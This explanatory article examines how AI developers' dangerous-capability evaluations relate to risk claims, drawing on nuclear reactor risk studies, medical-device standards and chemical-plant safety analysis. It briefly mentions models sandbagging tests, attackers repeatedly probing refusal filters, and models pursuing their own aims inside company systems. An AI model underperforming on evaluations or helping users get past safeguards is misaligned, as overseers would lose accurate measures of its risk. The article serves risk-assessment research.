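# From AI evaluation results to risk claims: what a sound risk assessment has to show

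## What separates a test result from a statement about risk

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as guiding laboratory work on a virus or breaking into computer networks. They publish the results in a document that most call a model card or system card. Based on those results, they state that the risk is low, acceptable, or high enough that the model needs extra protection before the public may use it.

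A risk assessment contains both evaluation results and risk claims. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, with a stated procedure and a result. A risk claim is a statement about how likely or how severe a named harm is, for a named system in a named setting. Supporting a risk claim with an evaluation result requires further evidence that the test does not provide. Engineers who build reactors, chemical plants and medical devices have had to provide such evidence for decades.

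Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly. That score is striking if practising virologists average 35% on the same questions, but unremarkable if a beginner with a search engine gets 68%. In either case, we still don't know how many people the model might help to kill, or with what probability.

### What a risk claim contains

A risk analysis answers three questions, according to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper that draws many of its examples from nuclear power. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each set of answers makes a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*, and the risk is the whole collection:

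R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common shortcut of calculating risk as probability times consequence. Under that formula, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is the same risk as one certain death, but few people would treat the two alike.

Without the probabilities, the triplets describe only a hazard, which is a source of possible harm. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries great risk in a rowboat but little on the liner Queen Elizabeth. A model's knowledge of virology is a hazard in the same sense, and a score of 70% is at best evidence about that hazard.

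Critics of an early reactor study had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed an extra category, with its own probability, for scenarios nobody has thought of. They also rejected the objection that data can be too scarce for probabilities. They distinguished frequency, which is counted from repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief, and argued that probabilities are needed precisely when data are scarce. This matters for AI because no one has a record of AI-assisted epidemics to count. However, an estimate based on belief is only as sound as the reasons its author can give.

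ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), issued as Guide 51 for people who write safety standards, defines risk more briefly as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The guide splits the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the virology model, these are how many would-be attackers use it, whether an attempt succeeds, and whether doctors contain the outbreak. The guide also counts misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee, so a developer who follows it cannot leave out attackers because they break the terms of service.

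### The chain from a score to a risk

Six things must be known before a result of 70% can support a claim about risk. If any one of them is missing, the claim is unsupported, however well the others are established.

In elicitation, testers try to bring out a model's full ability with tools, better prompts, repeated attempts or further training. A model that gets 70% on one try might get 85% with ten tries and a search tool, and an attacker can try as often as he likes. A score from weak elicitation is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies twice a year, notes in the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Meta ran sensitive biology tests without external tools and treated the results as a lower bound. Models can also do worse in tests than elsewhere, which is called sandbagging. *International AI Safety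 Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the limits of current testing.

A test must also be relevant, meaning that it measures a step that matters to the risk. Written questions test recall and reasoning, but growing a pathogen also takes laboratory skill. Google DeepMind has given the difficulty of capturing hands-on knowledge in text-based tests as a reason for laboratory trials. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which grew out of workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, says an evaluation should measure abilities relevant to an attack chain or risk scenario, under conditions that resemble real ones. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

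A baseline is what people could achieve, or how likely the harm would be, without the AI system. Uplift is the increase the system causes over that baseline. OpenAI asked 12 people with doctorates to take one of its tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and the expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. A model score of 70% would be remarkable by comparison, but comparing a model with experts does not measure uplift. To measure uplift, researchers have to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare how the two groups do.

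A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and with what resources. An AI model that answers textbook biology questions may add little for a trained biologist with a laboratory but a good deal for a group with money and no training, though that group may still fail at a step the questions didn't cover. A risk model adds a likelihood and a severity to the steps in a threat model; nuclear engineers draw theirs as fault trees and event trees. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), capability evaluations without a risk model "do not constitute direct measures of risk".

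Safeguards are measures meant to reduce the risk, such as training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limiting access. The developer has to know how effective they are against someone determined to get around them. ISO/IEC's guide ranks safe design above protective devices because experience shows that even well-designed guards fail or people defeat them.

The last step is to estimate how likely the outcome is and how severe it would be. Suppose that 50 people a year try to build a biological weapon and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. That makes one success every 20 years on average. Now suppose the model doubles the chance for anyone it helps. Without safeguards, it helps all 50 and the average becomes one success every 10 years. If safeguards keep 40 of the 50 from getting any help, it is one about every 17 years. A success might kill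 anywhere from ten people to ten million, and that range could affect the risk estimate more than all the other numbers.

The numbers in this calculation are invented, and the calculation does not use the 70% score. Using the score requires an argument that a model that answers 70% of these questions correctly would double these people's chances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats making that argument as an unsolved problem, partly because real tasks have fuzzy goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, and few evaluations involve representative numbers of human participants.

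### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most companies base their decisions on capability thresholds rather than estimates like these. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will act, usually by adding safeguards. A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and severity of harm that someone judges unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how one might be worded: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Older industries have actual figures. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable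 above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Risk depends on access and safeguards as well as ability. A model that crosses a capability threshold may pose little risk if only a few vetted laboratories can use it, while a weaker model may add more risk if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

Even so, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Capability is easier to measure, estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a numerical limit on risk gives a company a motive to produce low estimates. They propose using risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. A risk model then helps to identify the capability at which risk would exceed that limit, which becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards that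 would keep risk below the limit. If a company picks a threshold without a risk model, reaching it shows only that the AI model can do more than it could before. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought it unclear whether the thresholds in use kept risk to an acceptable level.

A threshold also has to be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues. OpenAI's framework falls short of this because it defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, without giving a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 0% on stating a fully quantitative tolerance for each risk.

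### Before and after safeguards

A pre-mitigation assessment covers a model without its safeguards. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. A post-mitigation assessment covers the system with its safeguards in place, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. In ISO/IEC's guide, the comparison is part of a cycle. Assessors identify the users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, find the hazards, and estimate the risk. If the risk is not tolerable, they reduce it and estimate again.

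A developer needs to test the virology model both with its safeguards and in its helpful-only version to tell how much depends on the safeguards, and so how well they have to work. If the model with safeguards scores 5% because it declines to answer, it may still have a great deal of knowledge, which anyone who finds a way past the refusals could get. A 70% score from the helpful-only version, on its own, doesn't show what a member of the public can get out of the product.

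According to the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, for example, Meta rated its model Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological harm without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. A developer can set out the whole argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases do not by themselves produce estimates of likelihood (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*), but a risk model can supply them.

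### What the AI Safety Index found

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) includes a brief version of the complaint that companies skip these links. It found that only three of the seven companies it graded, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. One of its six reviewers, whom the institute did not name, wrote that the reasoning that ties an evaluation to the risk, "with limitations and qualifications, is usually absent". The reviewer also had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous abilities in time to prevent significant harm. Based on this criticism, the institute advised Anthropic to explain in the model card why and how each evaluation relates to a particular risk.

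This is one expert's reading, and no count supports the word "usually". Readers can check it against the documents released that spring with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4. The panel also worked mostly from public material, so reasoning that a company kept private would look the same as reasoning nobody had done. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still called the validity of the tests weak and pressed Anthropic for quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

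By the summer of 2026 the index covered nine companies. On risk assessment Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic and OpenAI had each held a B six months earlier, though the panel's membership had changed in between and a small move in the grades proves little. The grading sheets are more informative. For chemical and biological risk they give these details about five of the nine flagship models:

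| Model | Company's decision | Elicitation reported | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Strong safeguards needed; below the threshold for novel weapons | Helpful-only versions, extended reasoning, biology tools | None; earlier trials with Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High" capability, below "Critical" | Repeated attempts, computer and browser access | None mentioned since GPT-5 |
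| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the alert threshold | Extended reasoning, multi-turn questions | None; earlier outside trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | "High risk" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | Helpful-only version, biology tools, up to ten answers per task | None mentioned |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | No risk level assigned | Version without safeguards | None mentioned |

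For the other four companies the sheets contain no details of such tests at all.

The leading companies now publish their reasons. Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 3.1 Pro gives accurate and actionable information, but that its instructions for the critical stages are not complete enough to significantly help an attacker with low or medium resources. This is a real argument from test results to a capability threshold, but it does not go beyond that threshold. None of the five entries includes an estimate of the probability of an attack or the number of casualties. Meta comes closest to making a risk claim, but it expresses its levels in words rather than numbers.

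Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found gaps in both companies' testing and their thresholds for action. One reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to test for. No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model under review, and the sheets list no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations. Thresholds were "rarely quantitative", a weakness the institute had noted in earlier editions, so the public has little way of knowing what evidence would oblige a company to strengthen its safeguards.

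## Nuclear power: how component failures became a stated risk

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to tell the public how likely a serious reactor accident was. It could not estimate this by counting accidents, because American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting their fuel. At 95% confidence, that record ruled out only fuel melting more often than once every 67 reactor-years.

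Any lower figure had to come from analysis. In March 1972 an adviser to the commission met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen believed he could produce an estimate by calculating how thousands of components might fail in combination. His team of 60 took three years and spent about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in January 1975, published the result that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its document number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

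### From a broken pipe to a release

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling should then flood the core, but it fails 1 time in 100, and when it fails the fuel melts. The containment building should hold in the radioactive material, but after a melt it fails 1 time in 10. The tree has three endings:

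| After the pipe breaks | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | About once in 1,010 years | Fuel stays intact |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | About once in 111,000 years | Fuel melts, little escapes |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | Once in 1,000,000 years | Large release |

The last figure is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10. A real plant has many possible starting events, and analysts add up the frequencies of all the paths that lead to the same ending. They have to estimate each probability given what has already happened on its path. For example, the 1 in 10 is the chance that containment fails after a melt, which may be far higher than the chance that it fails on an ordinary day.

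A fault tree supplies the figure of 1 in 100 for the cooling system. It starts from the failure and works backward through everything that could cause it, joining the causes with "and" or "or". Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that both depend on. Cooling fails if both pumps fail to start, or the valve sticks shut, or an operator switches the system off by mistake:

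(1/20 × 1/20) + 1/200 + 1/400 = 1/100

"And" multiplies the probabilities. "Or" adds them, which is close enough when they are small.

Test data enter at the bottom of this tree. An engineer tries to start a pump 1,000 times and it fails 50 times, which gives the failure rate of 1 in 20 used in the tree. If the true rate is 1 in 10, cooling fails about 1 time in 57 and the large release comes once in about 570,000 years. The pump test affects the answer, but someone who knew only the pump result couldn't say whether to expect a release every thousand years or every ten million. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI, that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

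The tree also shows which improvements would reduce risk most. In the invented plant, the valve causes half of all cooling failures, so a better valve would help more than better pumps. In the real study, a valve problem was also the largest contributor to the chance of a melt in one of the two reactor types. It involved a check valve, and operators had dealt with it by 1978.

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in five has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a crew fitting the same part wrongly in both, then both fail at least 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 400. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and testing a single pump would not reveal the dependence. In March 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other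 up.

### What Rasmussen's team concluded

The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors it expected by about 1980. To estimate deaths, it combined possible release sizes with weather records from reactor sites and census figures, 140,000 combinations in all. Most melts would kill nobody in the short term. It estimated the chance of an accident killing ten or more people at 1 in 3 million per plant per year, and of one killing a thousand or more at 1 in 100 million. The worst case in the study was 3,300 deaths, at about 1 in a billion. These results already have the form of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

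The executive summary, which far more people read, compared these figures with other risks. According to the summary, events such as fires, air crashes and earthquakes were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. It also put the chance of a hundred reactors killing a thousand people at the same level as that of a meteorite doing so.

Those comparisons counted only deaths soon after the accident. The study estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people soon afterward, but also cause about 170 cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. Several reviewers of the draft had asked the team to label its graphs "early fatalities", but it didn't. The NRC study gave its uncertainty as a factor of five either way on the probabilities and a factor of four on the number of deaths.

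### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress and outside scientists, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but poorly carried out. They couldn't tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but were certain that the range around it was too narrow. Lewis repeated this on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

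The reviewers' best example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. Experience showed that a single rod fails 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion times. If one rod failure in a hundred causes the other two to fail, the figure is one in a million. The team had little basis for choosing between these, so it took their geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two figures would have given about one in two million, roughly 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate from operating experience, which put the chance that the whole shutdown system would fail at four to five times the study's figure. That is a fairly modest correction, and the worse fault was that combining the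 two models' results into one number hid a millionfold disagreement between them.

Another example came from the Browns Ferry fire, in which four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours. The team fitted a standard probability curve to that single observation and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. But the valves had stopped because they ran out of the compressed air that powered them. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

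They also found the study "inscrutable". It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and a reader trying to follow one calculation had to go from the main report to an appendix and then to another. It often didn't state whether a number was a measurement, a model's output or somebody's judgment. The reviewers accepted the use of judgment, since experienced bookmakers set odds that match race results remarkably well, but they objected when it wasn't identified as judgment. The team had also handled criticism poorly. One outside reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version.

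Others disputed the size of the error, in both directions. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, had also reviewed the study, and *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were too optimistic by at most a factor of four and were probably pessimistic. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis committee, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the operating record had already proved them to be. The data available at the time could not have settled the dispute.

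In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It still supported the method where the data were good enough. Staff could use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

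Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators, both of which the study had named as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, the reviewers had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these findings. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the agency's historian, credits the accident with saving the method.

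So the study's ranking of dangers had been useful, but its estimate of the overall chance of a core melt looks less accurate in hindsight. If that chance was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, as the study estimated, the chance of a melt in the 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience cited in the review was about 3%. At the top of the study's stated range, it was about 15%. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one is consistent with the reviewers' suspicion that the range was too narrow.

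### What the standards demand now

The NRC's next major attempt, a study of five plants known as NUREG-1150, appeared in 1990. Its analysts gave uncertain inputs as ranges, ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and published the spread of results. Where data were missing, they used a formal procedure to get estimates from panels of specialists, and recorded the specialists' reasons. The analysts had reworked the study after outside reviewers criticised a first draft in 1987.

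American engineering societies have since written a standard for this kind of study, and the NRC endorses the standard in its guidance. Analysts must document their assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. They must also do sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption to see how much the conclusion changes. People who took no part in the study must review it.

In a sensitivity analysis of the invented reactor, doubling the failure rate of the pumps makes a large release 75% more likely. Raising the chance that containment fails after a melt from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 makes a large release five times as likely. An analyst with money for one more experiment should probably test the containment building, even though the pumps are far easier to test.

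Regulators consider more than calculated probabilities when they license reactors. The NRC says it combines them with qualitative engineering judgment, and it also enforces fixed requirements that apply regardless of the calculated risk. For example, emergency cooling has to work even if any one of its components fails.

Fixed rules are most useful where the calculation is weakest. Lewis's group did not trust anyone's figures for common-cause failures, so it recommended defending directly against the fires, floods and earthquakes that cause them. One such defence is a rule that the cables of backup systems must be kept apart. The Browns Ferry plant had broken that rule, which made its fire much more serious. Koessler and colleagues noted that numerical risk limits create a temptation to produce conveniently low estimates, and a fixed rule reduces that temptation.

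Touzet and colleagues, mostly from SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI risk management, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of everything else. Aviation, for instance, pairs its numerical limit on catastrophic failures with a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The researchers credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in such industries. That is plausible, but such a comparison can't separate the effect of the models from that of fixed rules, inspections and decades of accident investigation.

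AI developers would find the fixed half harder to copy. An engineer can guarantee that a cooling system survives the loss of a pump because she knows how the system works. The inner workings of a large AI model emerge from training rather than part-by-part design, and developers can explain them only in part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, fixed rules can govern what surrounds the model, such as who may download it, whether a filter checks every request, and who may switch the filter off. These rules ensure that a safeguard is in place, but they don't show how well it works.

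### What an AI evaluation report would need

A nuclear reviewer who applied the same standards to a company's report on, say, its model's biology tests would ask for these things:

- The path from the model's ability to the harm, step by step, with a note of which step each test informs.
- The source of every number, marked as measurement, model or judgment.
- A range for each uncertain quantity, carried through to the conclusion.
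- An account of which steps could fail together. Two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same request.
- The assumptions that would change the decision if they were wrong, and by how much they would have to be wrong.
- Enough detail for an outsider to redo the reasoning, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement.
- Review by people who did not do the work, with the company's answers to them.
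- The fixed safeguards that stay in place however low the estimated risk.
- A summary that is no more reassuring than the report behind it.

### Would the method work for AI?

There are serious reasons to doubt that a method built for reactors suits AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that the method assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, its decision process is opaque, and some of its errors look like correct answers.

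Reactor analysts could not list every failure either. WASH-1400 did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents, and the Browns Ferry fire broke out seven months before publication. Lewis and colleagues thought a complete list was impossible in principle and asked instead for reasonable assurance that whatever the analysts had left out was small. But Rasmussen's team had an advantage that AI analysts mostly lack. A large radioactive release can happen only if the fuel melts, so every accident that causes one must involve a physical event that engineers understand well. Some AI risks also have a necessary step. For example, anyone who wants to start an epidemic has to obtain a pathogen and spread it. It is hard to name such a step for a model that pursues its own aims inside a company's computer systems.

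Wisakanto and colleagues proposed an adapted method in 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* counts it among the few systematic attempts to bring nuclear and aviation practice to AI. Assessors work through a structured list of the system's features rather than starting from a few well-known attack scenarios. The list has four headings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors ask how each feature could contribute to harm, through the system's competence or incompetence, and how the features interact. They trace paths forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to what would make it possible. The resulting report card lists risk levels in broad bands and the assumptions behind them.

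*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this approach "robust and defensible", though Wisakanto co-wrote that paper. The approach makes assessors less likely to overlook a category of harm. It can't show that the risks they missed are small, and probably no method can at present for a general-purpose model. A company can still state which harms it looked for, how it looked, and which it left out.

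The lack of failure data for AI models is a harder problem. Pumps fail often enough to count, and pumps in chemical works are similar enough to those in reactors that data on one can inform estimates for the other. An AI model has no parts with their own failure rates, and its successor arrives within months. Lewis's group objected that Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Applying one AI model's risk estimate to the next is a larger extrapolation.

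Many steps in an AI risk model are not about AI. People can study how often amateurs succeed at a laboratory procedure, or how quickly hospitals notice an outbreak, without examining a neural network. Rasmussen's team, too, borrowed data from other industries and used expert judgment where it had none, and the reviewers accepted both. They worried about judgment mainly where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of a nuclear pressure vessel. Many of the important steps in AI risk models have the same problem. Specialists who estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic have never seen one, so they lack the feedback that makes bookmakers accurate. Their estimates can go into a risk model, but the ranges have to be wide. Where even a range would be guesswork, the advice from 1978 still seems right, which was to draw the tree and state the limits of knowledge without feeling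 obliged to fill in every number.

AI systems also face attackers, who look for weak points in a way that random faults do not. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model. If failures were random faults, 1 in 100 would be the right failure rate to enter in the fault tree. But an attacker who makes 200 attempts, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of success, has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If he then posts the successful prompt online, the filter fails for everyone who uses it.

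Nuclear history supports the critics on this point. WASH-1400 left sabotage out of its calculations, and Lewis's group called the omission proper because nobody could estimate the probability with any confidence. Regulators instead addressed sabotage through fixed security standards. Cybersecurity analysts do quantify the risk of attacks, by estimating how often they occur, how often they succeed and what they cost. But according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the existing frameworks assume human attackers whose methods change fairly slowly.

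It helps to separate how often attackers try from how often they succeed. Testers can measure whether an attacker with a stated skill level, a stated budget and a month of effort gets past the safeguards. The report can leave the number of such attackers as an open assumption. Analysts can also sometimes put an upper limit on the severity without estimating a probability. For example, WASH-1400 drew on other studies to argue that the worst sabotage would do no more damage than the worst accident.

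Most of the reviewer's list still applies despite these objections, because labelling judgments, stating ranges, testing assumptions and submitting to outside review don't require failure statistics. Analysts cannot produce a complete catalogue of failures, or a single probability of catastrophe with a narrow range around it. The nuclear engineers could not defend such a probability in 1978, even with much better data. Comparisons are more robust. Analysts may not know whether 5 or 500 people a year would attempt an attack, but if a safeguard keeps four out of five of them from getting any help from the model, it removes about 80% of the risk the model adds in either case. This holds only if the people it stops are as capable as the ones it misses.

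## Medical devices and chemical plants: risk before and after controls

Makers of medical devices and operators of chemical plants routinely compare the risk with a safeguard to the risk without it. Device makers follow ISO 14971, an international standard first published in 2000. Chemical companies use layer-of-protection analysis, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety developed with Dow and other companies in the 1990s. The two methods treat the risk before safeguards differently, which helps show when an assessor needs to know that risk.

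### From a hazard to a residual risk

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the current edition of the standard, requires each manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the level to the manufacturer. A single level for products as different as X-ray machines and wound dressings would mean little. The manufacturer writes its criteria into a plan before starting the analysis, so that the results can't influence them.

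An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in. To assess the pump's risks, the manufacturer first describes who will use it and for what, and how people might predictably misuse it. The manufacturer then looks for hazards, both in normal operation and when a part has failed, and traces how each hazard could reach a patient. For example, a nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump delivers the drug at ten times the intended rate, and the patient gets an overdose.

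The next step is to estimate the risk. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a guide by van Vroonhoven, who led the standard's working group, suggests splitting the probability of harm in two. P₁ is the chance that the dangerous situation arises, and P₂ is the chance that it then causes harm:

P = P₁ × P₂

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses set a dangerous rate in 1 infusion in 10,000, and that 1 in 20 of those patients suffers serious harm. The risk of serious harm is then 1 in 200,000 per infusion. If the manufacturer's plan allows no more than 1 in a million, the manufacturer has to reduce the risk.

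Like the ISO/IEC guide, the standard puts safe design first, followed by protective measures and then warnings and training. A safe design might use a motor too slow to deliver an overdose. If some patients need high rates, the manufacturer can add a protective measure, such as software that blocks any rate above a limit for the chosen drug.

The manufacturer must then verify separately that the final product includes the limit and that the limit reduces the risk. Inspecting the software would show whether the limit is there. To check that it reduces the risk, the manufacturer would probably have to watch nurses at work, because a nurse who picks the wrong drug from the menu also gets the wrong limit. If the software stops nine dangerous entries in ten, the residual risk is 1 in 2 million, which meets the criterion.

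Controls can create new risks. The same limit might delay a nurse who needs to give a high dose in an emergency, so the manufacturer has to follow the same steps for that risk. After dealing with each hazard, it judges all the remaining risks together, since many small ones can add up to a large one. If the result is unacceptable and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce the risk further, it may argue that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. If the evidence doesn't support this, it has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

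After a device is sold, manufacturers have to seek out reports from users and news of similar products. They reopen the risk assessment if a new hazard turns up or an estimated risk is no longer acceptable.

### How far ISO 14971 requires an estimate before controls

Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009) reproduces in full the previous edition of the standard, from 2007. That edition requires the manufacturer to estimate the risk of each dangerous situation and then decide whether to reduce it. If the risk already meets the criteria, the manufacturer can skip the control steps. The estimate may be in words, and if nobody can estimate the probability, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences instead.

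The first estimate determines whether the manufacturer has to act, but it need not describe a device without any protection. Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating a "theoretical" risk by leaving out a control that is always part of the design, and says this point often causes confusion.

His advice makes sense for the pump's insulated casing, because nobody would sell or use a pump without one. It is less convincing for the dose limit. A software fault could disable the limit while the pump kept running, and patients would then face the original risk of 1 in 200,000. The standard partly covers this case, because manufacturers have to consider hazards in fault conditions too.

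A reasonable rule is that an assessor needs to know the risk before controls whenever a control can fail, be removed or be bypassed while the product keeps working. An AI model's refusals and filters are controls of this kind.

### How reliable a safeguard has to be

Layer-of-protection analysis starts from the risk before safeguards. Analysts pick one accident, estimate how often something would set it off, and multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. This amounts to following the one path through an event tree on which every safeguard fails.

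Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm tells an operator to act, and this fails 1 time in 10. An automatic shut-off fails 1 time in 100. The reactor then bursts

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years.

Engineers also run the calculation backward to find how reliable a safeguard must be. If the company will tolerate at most 0.0001 bursts a year, and 0.1 a year would occur without safeguards, the safeguards together may fail at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or 1 time in 1,000. Since the alarm fails 1 time in 10, the shut-off may fail at most 1 time in 100.

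Two standards give such specifications a common scale, the safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industry. For a system that is rarely needed, SIL 1 means that it fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and SIL 2 means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. A higher level also requires the company to develop and maintain the system more rigorously.

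British fuel depots adopted the method after December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England. A large cloud of vapour formed and exploded, and the fire burned for several days. In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) analysed a similar accident at an invented depot. His figures are typical of those that companies send to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, where he works. Ships fill the tank 50 times a year. The depot's three safeguards are a high-level alarm, a level check by a second operator, and an automatic shut-off. He assumes that each fails 1 time in 10. For the alarm and the shut-off, that is the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 allows an assessment to assume for equipment that doesn't conform to the standard.

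| What starts the overflow | Explosions per million years, with the three safeguards | Extra safeguard needed for this cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low | 3.3 | SIL 1 |
| Operator lines up the wrong tank | 6.0 | SIL 1 |
| Operator miscalculates the free space | 6.0 | SIL 1 |
| Ship delivers too much | 6.0 | SIL 1 |
| Inlet valve sticks open | 0.7 | None |
| All five causes | 21.9 | SIL 2 |

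On these figures the depot would explode about once in 54 years without the three safeguards and once in 46,000 years with them. An explosion could kill people outside the depot, and Chambers's target is one explosion in 10 million years. Meeting that target requires a fourth safeguard that fails no more than about once in every 220 times it is needed, which makes it SIL 2.

Chambers has seen many companies analyse only one cause. In this example, an analyst who looked only at the worst cause would accept a safeguard that fails 1 time in 60, and the explosion would happen nearly four times as often as the target allows.

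### When safeguards share a fault

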